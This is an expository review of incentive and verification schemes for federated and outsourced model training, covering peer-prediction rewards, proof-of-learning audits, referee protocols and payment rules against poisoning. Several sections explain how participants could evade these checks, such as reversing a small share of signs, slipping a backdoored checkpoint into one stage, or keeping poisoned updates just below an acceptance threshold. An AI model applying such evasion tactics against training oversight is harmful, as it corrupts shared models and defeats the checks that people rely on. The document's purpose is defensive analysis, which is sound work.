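Two clients that both reverse their signs agree with each other as often as two honest ones. Suppose a fraction z of a large group reverses its signs, and the server picks peers at random. An honest client then earns 0.18(1 − z) from honest peers and loses 0.18z to manipulators, for a net reward of 0.18(1 − 2z). A manipulator's net reward is −0.18(1 − 2z).

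| Fraction reversing their signs | Honest client | Manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.036 | 0.036 |

If more than half of the clients are attackers, the server pays them and charges honest clients. Witt and colleagues argue that no peer-prediction mechanism can avoid this without an outside source of truth, because the server has only the reports. If everyone called cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", the pattern of agreement would be the same as if everyone were honest. KFCA therefore needs an honest majority, as robust aggregation does.

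The limit of one half applies only when clients gain nothing from the attack itself. The incentive to stay honest is the gap between the two columns, 0.36(1 − 2z), which shrinks as more clients manipulate. If a client gains the equivalent of 0.1 points from outside the scheme by reversing its signs, the attack becomes profitable once 36 per cent of the group has joined.

A server could add clients of its own that always report honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh claim that even a small chance of a trusted worker on each task makes honest work essentially the only equilibrium. That protection looks weaker in this example. If a tenth of the peers are trusted and all the rest reverse their signs, a manipulator still earns 0.144, while a client that switches to honesty earns −0.144. No single manipulator therefore has a reason to switch, even though the trusted clients make universal honesty the arrangement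 that pays clients the most.

Clients might also agree on something other than their private data. Two essay graders could both grade by length, for example, and agree more often than if they had read the essays. If two clients both reported a shared cue that was + half the time, each would earn 0.5, far more than the 0.18 from honest reporting. Gao and colleagues had pointed out this limitation. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge it and mention Gao and colleagues' remedy of checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Clients in federated learning have information in common, since they all receive the same model every round.

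Witt and colleagues also sketch a version that runs on a blockchain. Clients commit to their reports before anyone reveals them, and a verifiable lottery chooses the pairs, so a client can't copy its peer or choose a friendly one. These steps don't prevent a Sybil attack, in which one participant opens enough accounts to form a majority. Witt and colleagues suggest admitting only known members or requiring a deposit for each account, and leave tests against such attacks to future work.

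### Honest clients who disagree

If two clients find the right signs with probabilities p and p′, their average reward is

(2p − 1)(2p′ − 1)/2.

A client that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.18 when paired with an equally accurate peer. A hospital with unusual patients might match the best direction for the shared model on only 60 per cent of parameters. With the same peer, it would earn 0.06, a third as much for the same work. If it matched on only 40 per cent, the hospital would lose 0.06 by reporting honestly and could earn 0.06 by reversing all its signs.

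Witt and colleagues consider this last case unlikely. They argue that clients start each round from the same model and reduce the same kind of loss, so differences in their data make the signs noisier without reversing most of them. They tested this on MNIST with five clients, whose shares of the ten digits ranged from nearly equal to very unequal. The sign condition held for every pair of clients at every split, but under the most unequal one the honest reward was only 0.039, which means two honest clients agreed on about 54 per cent of parameters. For a language model that sorts news articles by topic, they report that the condition held at every split except the most unequal, for which they give no result. They expect the reward to fall to zero if two clients' data don't overlap at all.

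Clients should also agree less as training succeeds. In the earlier example with four clients, the gradients at the shared optimum add up to zero, so some clients' updates must raise the parameter while others lower it. Even clients with similar data will disagree more often near the optimum, because the true gradient is small there and many of the signs are due to chance. A server that paid the same amount per point throughout training would therefore deter manipulation least in the final rounds.

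### Tests on language models and circuit boards

Witt and colleagues tested KFCA on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, one each for general language, finance, medicine and code. The clients trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model. Each of the 10 or 20 clients held an equal random share of the data, and two clients took part in each of the ten rounds. The sign condition held in every round.

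| What the client sent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Honest on 75% of parameters, random on the rest | About half the honest reward |
| Honest on 50% | About a quarter |
| Honest on 25% | Close to zero |
| All zeros, or random noise | About zero |
| Every sign reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 |

Clients that sent updates from earlier rounds earned less the older those updates were.

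Some of these figures don't fit the payment formula. A client that is honest on 75 per cent of parameters and random on the rest should earn 75 per cent of the honest reward, since random signs add nothing on average. A client that reverses every sign should lose exactly as much as an honest client earns, but the smallest loss was 0.37 and the smallest honest reward was 0.21. The ranking of the strategies is probably more reliable than the amounts.

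The test was also easy, because the clients' data came from one distribution and each manipulator faced an honest peer. The results don't show what happens when clients collude or when their data come from different distributions.

In a second application, five clients trained a small network to spot missing components on circuit boards, using 672 images from a production line. Factories can't always pool such images or maintain a common test set. KFCA gave a lower reward to the one client with poor data and similar rewards to the other four. This suggests that the method can identify poor data on a real task, but none of the clients was trying to manipulate it.

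### Comparison with Shapley values

When there is a test set, a common way to divide rewards is by the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A client's Shapley value is how much it improves the model when it joins the clients already taking part, averaged over every order in which the clients could join.

Witt and colleagues give an example with three clients and a model that starts at 10 per cent accuracy. Client 1's data alone would bring it to 70 per cent, client 2's to 75 and client 3's to 80. Clients 1 and 2 together reach 85, clients 1 and 3 reach 90, clients 2 and 3 reach 95, and all three reach 98. Client 1 adds 60 points if it joins first, 10 if it joins second and 3 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is about 24.3 points. Clients 2 and 3 get 29.3 and 34.3. The three values add up to 88, the whole improvement. (The formulas printed in the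 paper use the wrong weights, so their results don't add up to 88.)

An exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of clients, which means 1,024 groups for ten clients and over a million for twenty. In practice, servers estimate the values from a sample of groups or combine existing updates instead of retraining.

Witt and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST with ten clients, in five settings that varied the amount, balance and quality of their data. KFCA's rewards were closer on average to the exact Shapley values than Correlated Agreement's were, and took orders of magnitude less time to compute. When checked against a test set, the rewards for agreement therefore roughly tracked how useful each client's data were, but all ten clients reported honestly.

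Some of the time saved comes from comparing fewer pairs of clients. With 1,000 clients, checking every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while giving each client five random peers takes 5,000. Witt and colleagues count every pair for the older rule, but Lv and colleagues' version also used five random peers, so its number of comparisons needn't grow with the square of the number of clients. KFCA still saves time by not estimating correlations for each pair.

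Clients can also manipulate contribution scores. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates attacks that inflate a client's score under several published methods, including one based on Shapley values.

### Small manipulations with an outside gain

Peer prediction assumes that people care what they report only because it affects their payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. The competitors in Dorner and colleagues' model have this kind of motive.

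KFCA can still deter such a client if the payment it loses is larger than its outside gain. But the loss depends on how many signs the client changes, not on how much harm the change does. Let R be the honest client's average pay per round. By the payment formula, reversing a share s of the signs costs the client 2sR, so honesty is the better choice only when

g ≤ 2sR,

where g is the outside gain. Reversing all the signs costs twice the honest pay, but reversing 1 per cent costs 2 per cent of it. With R = 10, the server could deter this smaller manipulation only if the client gained no more than 0.2 from it. Deterring a gain of 2 would require paying every honest client 100 a round. The tests on language models suggest that partial manipulation may cost about twice as much as the formula predicts, but even then the server would have to pay 50.

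The server would also struggle to notice the change. In the 80 per cent example, reversing 1 per cent of the signs lowers the average score by 0.0036, but with one peer and 1,000 bonus parameters, the score typically varies by about 0.022 by chance.

A client can also manipulate the model without changing any signs. KFCA bases rewards only on signs, but the server averages the full updates, so a client that multiplies its honest update by 100 earns the same reward. Chakarov and colleagues' charge for update size deters this exaggeration. Combining the charge with KFCA's reward might work well, since the reward would give clients a reason to train. However, clients could still shrink their updates to reduce the charge, because a tiny update with the right signs earns the full reward.

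Alternatively, the server could average only the signs of the updates. Each client would then have the same limited influence on every parameter, and exaggerating or shrinking an update would have no effect. But the model would lose information about how large each change should be. If one hospital's update contained a large change to a parameter and nine others contained tiny changes in the opposite direction, the parameter would move in the direction of the nine.

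## Checking only part of the training work, and paying the checkers

Agreement with other clients is only indirect evidence that a client trained honestly. A more direct test is to repeat the client's training and compare the results, as the boss does with outsourced jobs in Belenkiy and colleagues' scheme. Repeating all of the training would double the computation, but repeating a small random part may be enough.

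An ordinary federated server can't do this because it doesn't have the clients' data. The method suits open networks whose members train on public data, or consortia whose members would let an auditor work inside their systems.

### Proof-of-learning

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer saves a copy of the parameters (a checkpoint) at regular intervals. A checker can then repeat only the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.

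Jia and colleagues' checker repeated the stages of training that changed the model most, on the assumption that a forger would need to make large changes. It also accepted small discrepancies, because training uses examples in random order and no two runs match exactly. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that a forger could keep every change small and stay within the accepted discrepancy. In 2023, Fang and colleagues, who included all the method's inventors, argued that a provably secure version would first require solving hard open problems in learning theory.

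Nobody has found a reliable way to verify a whole training run that takes much less computation than training again. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a weaker standard, incentive security. Some cheating may go undetected, but a trainer must never earn more on average by skipping work than by doing it.

Their protocol was designed for blockchains that reward useful computation. It runs as follows:

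1. The system publishes the dataset, the starting parameters and the training settings. It derives a random seed from the latest block of the blockchain and the trainer's identity.
2. The trainer works through T stages, using the seed to decide the order of the examples. After each stage it saves a checkpoint and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes.
3. The trainer publishes all T hashes, so it can't alter a checkpoint afterwards without being noticed.
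4. The checker picks α stages at random and asks for the checkpoints before and after each one.
5. The checker compares these checkpoints with the hashes and repeats the α stages with the same seed. If anything differs, the trainer loses its reward, and its deposit if the system requires one.

The seed fixes the order of the examples, so the two results should match almost exactly, and a forger cannot pass off a fake result as normal variation. A trainer also cannot reuse a finished model that it owns or has stolen, because it would have to train the model again with the new seed.

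### Why a small sample can deter shortcuts

Suppose a job has 1,000 stages that cost 1 each, the reward is 2,000 and there is no deposit. The table shows a trainer's average profit if the checker is honest.

| Share of stages skipped | One stage checked | Ten stages checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 900 | −206 |
| 50% | 500 | −498 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Even one random check meets the deterrence condition and makes honesty the best choice, as long as the reward exceeds the cost of the work. A trainer that skips a tenth of the work saves a tenth of the cost but has a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole reward.

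Zhao and colleagues require more checks because they allow for two complications. On a blockchain, trainers may race for a single reward, so a shortcut also improves the chance of finishing first. And a checker may examine a false stage without exposing it. If κ is the probability that examining a false stage exposes it, and β is the cost of the work divided by the reward, their theorem for trainers without deposits requires

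α ≥ 2 ln(T/β)/κ,

plus a second lower limit that matters mainly when the race is intense. With T = 1,000, β = 0.5, κ = 0.5 and no race, the checker has to examine 31 stages. A job of a million stages needs only 59. The reward must also be slightly larger than an honest trainer needs to break even.

If a caught trainer also pays a fine of γ times the reward, the number of checks needed no longer depends on the length of the job. Without a race, α only has to exceed β/(γκ). A fine equal to the reward (γ = 1) reduces the number of checks from 31 to two.

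The share of work that the checker repeats therefore shrinks as jobs get longer, in proportion to (log T)/T without a deposit and 1/T with one. Jia and colleagues' checker instead repeats a fixed share of every job.

### The verifier's dilemma

These results assume that the checker actually checks the work. Checking costs money, and if the scheme works, no rational trainer cheats and every check succeeds. A checker can then save money by reporting "success" without checking. If all checkers do this, trainers can again cheat without being caught. This is called the verifier's dilemma.

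Zhao and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no system of payments can make honest training and honest checking a Nash equilibrium in which no party randomizes. When everyone else is honest, a checker who reports "success" without checking makes the same report and receives the same payment as one who checks, but avoids the cost of checking.

Theorem 5.3 shows that paying checkers a bonus for catching cheats fails when cheating is rare. Checking pays only if the rate of cheating times the bonus exceeds the cost of a check. If a check costs 1 and the bonus is 50, more than 2 per cent of trainers must cheat for checking to pay. That figure assumes the most favourable case, in which a single check exposes any cheat. If cheats skip only a tenth of their stages, one check finds them a tenth of the time, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

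Raising the bonus to 500 would lower the threshold from 2 to 0.2 per cent, but no finite bonus brings it to zero. A bonus larger than what a caught trainer loses also invites fraud, because a trainer can cheat on purpose, expose itself from a second account and collect the bonus.

Checkers may also skip part of their work. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues asked each checker to examine 50 stages and paid it twice the cost of doing so. When no trainers cheated, a checker's best strategy was to examine none. Even when a substantial share of trainers cheated by skipping a tenth of their stages, examining 20 to 30 stages was enough to find most of the cheats, so checkers had a reason to stop there.

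### Paying checkers for finding flags

Zhao and colleagues solve the dilemma by giving checkers something to find in honest work. The trainer marks a random share of its stages as "flags" by training them with a different seed. A flagged stage still improves the model. The trainer commits to its list of flags in advance but reveals it only after the checkers have committed to their reports.

The two kinds of flag each have their own seed. A checker first repeats a stage with the normal seed. If the result doesn't match, the checker tries one of the flag seeds at random. If that result matches, it reports that kind of flag, and otherwise it reports the other. With only one kind, a checker could report "flag" whenever the normal seed failed, without doing the second test.

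Suppose the trainer is honest, a fifth of the stages carry flags, and repeating a stage costs 1. At the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues recommend, a checker earns 11 for each flag it identifies correctly and loses 22 for each wrong report.

| What the checker does | Average profit per stage |
|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 1.0 |
| Tests the normal seed but guesses the kind of flag | −2.1 |
| Reports "normal" without testing | −4.4 |
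| Reports one kind of flag without testing | −18.7 |

(The paper's formula gives 1.1 for the honest checker because it undercounts the second test.) The honest checker profits even if nobody cheats, which no bonus for catching cheats could achieve.

To settle disagreements between a checker and a trainer, the system also has five checkers examine the same stages and requires at least three to agree. A false stage matches none of the seeds, so an honest checker reports whichever flag it didn't try. A cheat that has listed the stage as a flag has a one-in-two chance that the majority names the same kind, which is why κ is 0.5 in the earlier calculation.

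If one of the five checkers colludes with the trainer, κ falls to 5/16, and the checkers have to examine 60 per cent more stages to compensate. If two collude, κ falls to 1/8, and they have to examine 300 per cent more. Three colluding checkers control the vote, and one participant with several accounts might obtain three places, because checkers can join freely until all five are full.

The payments also work less well when cheating is common, because honest checkers disagree about a false stage purely by chance, and those in the minority lose 22. With the figures above, Zhao and colleagues' theorem guarantees honest checking only if at most about 3 per cent of trainers cheat. By contrast, a bonus for catching cheats motivates checkers only when there is enough cheating to find.

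### What the checks cost

Zhao and colleagues tested the full scheme on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR images. Each job had 1,000 stages, a fifth of them flagged. The reward was twice the computing cost, and there was no deposit. Forged records and models trained elsewhere never passed. Trainers that did only part of the work sometimes passed, but when each checker examined at least ten stages, these trainers lost money unless they had trained at least 90 per cent of the stages honestly.

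With 50 stages checked, a job took 2,782 seconds to train and each checker took 171 seconds, which is 6.1 per cent of the training time. The five checkers together add about 31 per cent.

The checkers' fees exceed the cost of their computing. At the recommended rate, five checkers examining 50 stages each would earn about 550 in total on a job that costs 1,000 to train. If trainers deposited an amount equal to their reward, each checker would need to examine only two stages, and the total fees would fall to 22. However, requiring deposits would exclude trainers who can't afford them.

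Sending the checkpoints also uses bandwidth. In the CIFAR test, each checker received 658 megabytes, or 18 per cent of the data generated in training, although each stage's saved data took up only about 3.6 megabytes. A model with seven billion parameters at four bytes each has checkpoints of 28 gigabytes. Checking 50 separate stages would require sending each checker about 2.8 terabytes.

### Sabotage and poisoned data

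Checking a sample of stages deters lazy trainers because skipping more stages saves more work but also raises the risk of detection. The gain from sabotage need not grow with the number of stages faked. A trainer could do 999 stages honestly and replace the model with a backdoored one in the last. Checking the last stage every time wouldn't help much, because the trainer could make the switch a stage earlier and then continue honestly from the false checkpoint.

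With 50 of 1,000 stages checked and κ = 0.5, the checkers expose a single false stage only about 2.5 per cent of the time. At that probability, the threat of losing a reward of 2,000 deters sabotage only if the outside gain is no more than about 49. A saboteur that needs ten false stages goes undetected 78 per cent of the time. If deposits have reduced the sample to two stages, which is enough to deter lazy trainers, the saboteur goes undetected 99 per cent of the time.

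Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some trainers may profit from a corrupted model. They suggest that trainers also publish a compressed record of their checkpoints, so checkers can look for unusually large changes and examine those stages first. This would limit the harm a single false stage could do, but they leave the details and tests to future work.

A more basic limit is that checking the training does not detect poisoned data. A checker repeats the prescribed training on the dataset it receives, so if the labels are wrong, the trainer and the checker compute the same harmful update and the check succeeds. The mislabelling clients in Yin and colleagues' experiment would pass every time if they trained correctly.

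In Zhao and colleagues' protocol the dataset comes with the job, so the trainer can't substitute its own, whereas in federated learning each client supplies its own data. Publishing a hash of the dataset before training would stop a client from changing the data later, but it wouldn't show that the data were right to begin with. Networks that assign public data to their members avoid part of this problem if they can test that each member used the data it received.

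Secure hardware may allow checks on private data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with, to repeat selected training steps. The checks run in the background, so the graphics processor doesn't wait for them. A hospital could in principle run such a check on its own premises and send the server only the result. The result would show that the hospital had trained as instructed, but not whether its labels were correct.

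### Two trainers and a referee

A server can give the same job to two trainers instead of hiring checkers, and investigate only if their results differ. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the investigation takes little enough computation that a referee that couldn't train the model can carry it out.

The trainers first compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the interval in which they diverged. They rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, narrowing it until they reach a single training step. They then compare hashes within the step to find the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, where the same inputs gave different outputs. The referee reruns only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers rerun less than 6 per cent of the job.

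This method finds a difference between the two trainers' work even if it is in a single step, so it catches small sabotage that a random sample could miss. But at least one trainer must be honest. If both submit the same false result, as Belenkiy and colleagues' lazy contractors might, there is no dispute to resolve.

Honest trainers must also get identical results, but they often don't when their hardware differs. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that always adds numbers in the same order. It made training a language model with about a billion parameters roughly 60 per cent slower on one type of graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues instead propose using high numerical precision and accepting results that differ by a very small amount.

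The table compares the total computing required with the amount needed to train once without checks. The figure for two trainers combines the duplicated training with the 60 per cent slowdown. The figure for sampling excludes any extra computing needed to make results reproducible.

| Method | Total computing cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | At least 10,000 times | None about the trainer's motives |
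| Two trainers and a referee | About 3.2 times | At least one trainer is honest |
| Five checkers, 50 of 1,000 stages | About 1.3 times | The trainer is rational and most checkers are honest |

The figure for cryptographic proofs comes from Arun and colleagues, who cite a proof that took about 15 minutes for a single training step of a small network. Two trainers and a referee protect against sabotage better than sampling does, if the budget allows for them. For long jobs where laziness is the main concern, sampling is much cheaper.

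### Choosing whom to audit

A server that can't check every client also has to choose which ones to check. Kim and colleagues propose a greedy rule in which the server repeatedly adds the client whose audit would most reduce the expected harm. If each extra audit helps less than the one before, the rule achieves at least 63 per cent of the reduction that the best possible choice would.

But clients can exploit a predictable rule. Jia and colleagues also checked the most suspicious work first, and forgers learned to make their work look unsuspicious. A server could use part of its checking budget on high-risk clients and the rest on clients chosen at random, so that no client can be sure of avoiding a check.

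Random audits can also measure how much harm manipulation does overall. Kim and colleagues tested this with six patterns of manipulation. When they audited a quarter of the clients, their estimates ranked the patterns by harm almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). When they audited half, the correlation was only 0.77, even though the individual estimates were more precise. This suggests six patterns are too few to show what share of clients a server should audit.

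### Measuring how easily clients can game a score

If a server pays for a measured score, a client can train as instructed and still raise the score without improving the model. Kim and colleagues call this metric gaming. They tested it with 30 clients that trained models to classify pictures of clothing. The public score covered only five of the ten classes. Nine clients left the five hidden classes out of their training and fitted their models to the public test. Accuracy on the public classes rose from 86.8 to 97.2 per cent, while accuracy on the hidden classes fell from 89.8 to 86.2 per cent.

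Their manipulability index measures how far a single client can raise the score without a matching rise in true welfare. For each change of behaviour available to a client, it divides the rise in the score by the rise in welfare plus a small constant ε, and takes the largest result. A fall in welfare counts as zero. With ε = 0.01, a change that raises both the score and welfare by 0.10 gives 0.10/0.11, or about 0.9, while a change that raises only the score by 0.10 gives 0.10/0.01, or 10.

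The index can compare two scoring rules, but its size means little on its own. Halving ε would double an index of 10. A trick that ruins the model also gets the same value as a harmless one if both raise the score equally. The index is zero only if no client can raise the score at all, even by honest improvement, though Kim and colleagues present zero as proof that no gaming is possible.

### Penalties that suppress useful cooperation

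Here α is the size of the penalty, not the number of stages checked. Kim and colleagues call the smallest penalty that stops harmful gaming α_min, and the largest that still leaves useful cooperation worthwhile α_benign. Clients might cooperate usefully by sharing information that helps them calibrate their models. A penalty can discourage this if cooperating clients look suspicious, perhaps because their updates become unusually similar.

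Suppose gaming the score earns a hospital 100 and makes it 10 percentage points more likely to be penalised. The penalty must exceed 100/0.10 = 1,000 to deter the hospital. Suppose also that two clinics gain 5 each by sharing calibration data, but each becomes 2 percentage points more likely to be penalised. They stop cooperating once the penalty exceeds 5/0.02 = 250, so any penalty large enough to stop the gaming also stops the cooperation.

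Kim and colleagues state in a proposition that α_min is never greater than α_benign, which would rule out this case. But they concede in their proof that the range between the thresholds may be empty, and the example satisfies their assumptions, so the order isn't guaranteed. A server should estimate both thresholds before it raises penalties.

Better detection can create a safe range of penalties where none existed. If an improved audit made the gaming hospital 50 percentage points more likely to be penalised instead of 10, a penalty above 200 would deter it, and the clinics would keep cooperating at penalties up to 250. Alternatively, the server could let clients declare their cooperation in advance, so that similar updates from the two clinics no longer count against them.

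Kim and colleagues' simulations provide little evidence that such a range exists in practice. With 30 per cent of clients gaming the score, raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1.5 hardly changed participation, which fell from 63.7 to 63.2 per cent. Welfare rose only from 0.316 to 0.340, compared with 0.952 when nobody gamed the score. The gaming clients followed a fixed strategy, so no penalty could have made them honest. Kim and colleagues nevertheless interpret these results as showing a range in which penalties help without discouraging cooperation.

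Penalties can also drive clients away in stages. In Kim and colleagues' model, each client stays only if the benefit of taking part exceeds its own threshold, and that benefit depends on how many others take part. If a harsher penalty pushes participation below a tipping point, the shared model loses value for the remaining clients, so more of them leave. Kim and colleagues propose switching to a safer set of rules before that point. Those rules have to keep honest clients from leaving, so if false alarms are driving them out, stricter audits with the same error rate could make the decline worse.

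## Paying for updates that pass a private test and rejecting the rest

Repeating a client's training doesn't reveal wrong labels. A server that holds some correctly labelled examples can instead test the model the client sends back. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) use one such test both to pay clients and to filter their updates. They claim that this makes poisoning economically irrational.

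### The payment rule and its two theorems

The server keeps 200 clean examples private. In each round, every client trains the current model on its own data and returns the result. The server then measures each returned model's loss on the 200 examples. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes its model in an equal average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Taking part costs each client 2, so an honest client that passes gains 8.

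The first theorem is that an honest client gains on average from participating if the reward is larger than its cost divided by its chance of passing. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, any chance above 0.2 is enough.

The second theorem concerns poisoning. If a poisoned update passes the private test with probability v, the attacker earns 10v − 2 on average. Commey and colleagues take v to be close to zero because a model trained on wrong labels does badly on correctly labelled examples. The attacker then loses about 2 a round, and would do better to stay out or train honestly.

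Unlike penalties for distance from the average and payments for agreement, this rule needs no honest majority. A client's pay depends only on its own update and the server's test, so clients can't raise one another's pay by agreeing on a false update.

However, the second theorem compares honest training only with poisoning, and the rule appears to leave free-riders better off than honest clients. Commey and colleagues don't name their loss function, but the usual one for classifying images is cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, a model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30, which passes. A client could therefore return the model it received without training it, collect 10 and avoid the training cost of 2. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help late in training, when the received model is already good. The server would have to pay for improvement over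 that model instead.

### Accuracy with up to half the clients flipping labels

Commey and colleagues divided MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) unevenly among 100 clients and trained for 40 rounds. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the clients were malicious and relabelled every image as the next class, so that in MNIST a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The baselines were federated averaging (FedAvg) and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

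| Dataset | Malicious clients | FedAvg | Krum | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 50% | 35.4% | 0.33% | 80.7% |

The abstract gives the advantage over FedAvg on MNIST with 50 per cent attackers as 51.7 percentage points, but the results give it as 53.2. The smaller figure matches the fall in FedAvg's accuracy between 30 and 50 per cent attackers, so the abstract seems to report that fall by mistake.

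Commey and colleagues also describe Krum's 0.33 per cent accuracy as close to random, but guessing among ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time. A model can score almost zero only if it has learned the wrong labels well, so Krum had probably selected a malicious client's update. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar 1.03 per cent for Krum on FashionMNIST when eight of ten clients flipped labels. Krum's guarantee doesn't apply when half the clients are malicious.

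The reported payments also contain an error. On MNIST with 50 per cent attackers, Commey and colleagues report a total of 31,200, which they describe as both revenue and the server's expenditure. But the 50 honest clients can earn at most 20,000 in 40 rounds. The reported total equals an honest client's average profit per round multiplied by 100 clients and 40 rounds, as if the attackers had been honest. The honest clients' profits imply that the server paid them about 19,600.

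### Why the accuracy comes from rejection

The simulated attackers flip labels in every round, whatever they earn. No client in the experiment responds to the payments, so paying nothing would have produced the same accuracy. The results are therefore evidence that a loss threshold can exclude label-flippers, not that payments deter them.

The theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it defines a client's utility as its payment minus its cost. A client with that utility has no reason to flip labels in the first place. To represent an attacker, the utility needs a term B for the average outside gain per round. If honest updates always pass, honesty earns 8 and poisoning earns 10v − 2 + B. The attack pays when

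B > 10(1 − v).

The general deterrence condition applies here with a reward of 10 and no fine. Even if the test catches every poisoned update, a competitor with an outside gain of 20 earns 18 by attacking and 8 by being honest. To deter it, the server would have to double the reward for every client. A fine would cost the server less, but some honest clients would have to pay it. Honest clients' average profit of 7.56 to 7.79 implies that 2 to 4 per cent of their updates failed the test.

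In many cases the attacker gains only if its update reaches the model. If that gain is G and v is 0.05, the average outside gain is 0.05G, and the attack beats honesty only if G is above 190. If the server rejected updates that failed the test but paid nobody, the attacker's alternative would be to stay out, and it would attack if G were above 40, because 0.05G would then exceed its cost of 2. Payment therefore adds protection when G is between 40 and 190. The experiment does not include an attacker of this kind.

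### Experiments that would separate payment from rejection

If the attackers ignore payment, two of the missing comparisons can be worked out from the existing results. On MNIST with half the clients malicious, paying clients without rejecting any updates would give roughly FedAvg's accuracy of 43.5 per cent, while rejecting updates without paying anyone would give the same 96.7 per cent as the full mechanism.

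An experiment to measure deterrence would need simulated clients that choose how to act. Each client would learn the reward and the threshold, then train honestly, poison its update, free-ride or stay out, whichever paid best. The experimenter would vary the reward and the outside gain, with and without rejection, and record the number of attacks and the model's accuracy. With B = 5 and a test that catches nearly every poisoned update, payment alone should be enough to get attackers to train honestly. With B = 50 it should not be enough, and protecting the model would depend on rejecting poisoned updates.

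MNIST is a poor dataset for this test because extra honest data hardly improves the model. When the number of honest clients fell from 70 to 50, accuracy under the payment rule fell by only 0.24 points on MNIST and 1.22 on FashionMNIST. Turning attackers into honest clients could therefore add little accuracy. The benefit would be easier to see if the attackers held data that the other clients lacked.

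The analysis should also let attackers choose how strongly they poison. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) models an adversary that knows the acceptance rule in advance and earns a reward only if its input passes. It does best by keeping its distortion small enough for the server to accept. The attackers in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* also poison at equilibrium, but only partially.

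An attacker of this kind can manipulate its model heavily and still pass a threshold of 2.5, because even a model that only guesses would pass. If the loss were convex, the average of the accepted models would also have a loss below 2.5 on the server's examples, but that guarantee is too weak to be useful. Neural networks lack even this guarantee because their loss isn't convex.

A simpler experiment would measure how much clients earn with each strategy, as *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* does for payments based on agreement. Including clients that return the received model unchanged would show whether free-riding is profitable.

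Other researchers have tested rejection without payment. Loss function-based rejection (Fang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on a clean dataset, but the server must be told the number of attackers. *FedGuard* (2025) uses this method as a baseline. FedGreed, by Kritharakis and colleagues, works without that number. The server ranks the clients' models by their loss on trusted data, starts with the best one and keeps averaging in the next for as long as the average improves.

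Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed with ten clients, five of which flipped labels. When the clients' data differed mildly, average accuracy was 97.9 per cent on MNIST and 86.6 per cent on FashionMNIST. When the data differed strongly, it was 94.2 and 72.4 per cent. The data in Commey and colleagues' test were between these two settings in unevenness, and accuracy was also in between, at 96.7 and 80.7 per cent. The comparison is rough, because FedGreed had far fewer clients and used 5,000 trusted images instead of 200, but it suggests that a filter can reach similar accuracy without paying clients.

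FedGreed would also have been a fairer baseline than FedAvg or Krum, neither of which uses clean data. The 200 clean examples are a trusted data source, although Commey and colleagues say that their method doesn't rely on one.

### What a clean test set costs, and whom it disadvantages

Testing an MNIST client's model on 200 images takes roughly 4 per cent as much computation as a round of training, in which the client goes through about 600 images three times. Obtaining the test images may be much harder than running the test. Anyone can label 200 handwritten digits, but medical images need specialists to label them, and the test set has to represent patients at every hospital. If a disease appears in 1 per cent of cases, a random set of 200 contains two examples on average and has a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

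A single threshold also disadvantages honest clients whose data differ from the test set. Suppose a client has only two of the ten classes, and training on them makes its model perform badly on the other eight. If the model's loss is 0.1 on the two familiar classes and 4 on the rest, its average loss on a balanced test is 3.22 and the server rejects it. The client loses 2 each time this happens, but could have earned 10 by returning the received model without training, so it has an especially strong reason to free-ride.

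In the MNIST experiment with 50 per cent attackers, about 42 of the 2,000 honest updates failed the test. One unusual client could have failed in every round, or most clients could have failed once. The average profit rose towards its maximum of 8 as training continued, so most failures probably came early and didn't fall on one client throughout. Clients with more unusual data might not recover like this.

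Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured which honest clients a filter rejects when training gives more influence to clients for whom the shared model works badly. This weighting makes those clients send larger updates. A filter that removes large updates rejected 22 to 36 per cent of the updates from the one-fifth of honest clients with the highest losses.

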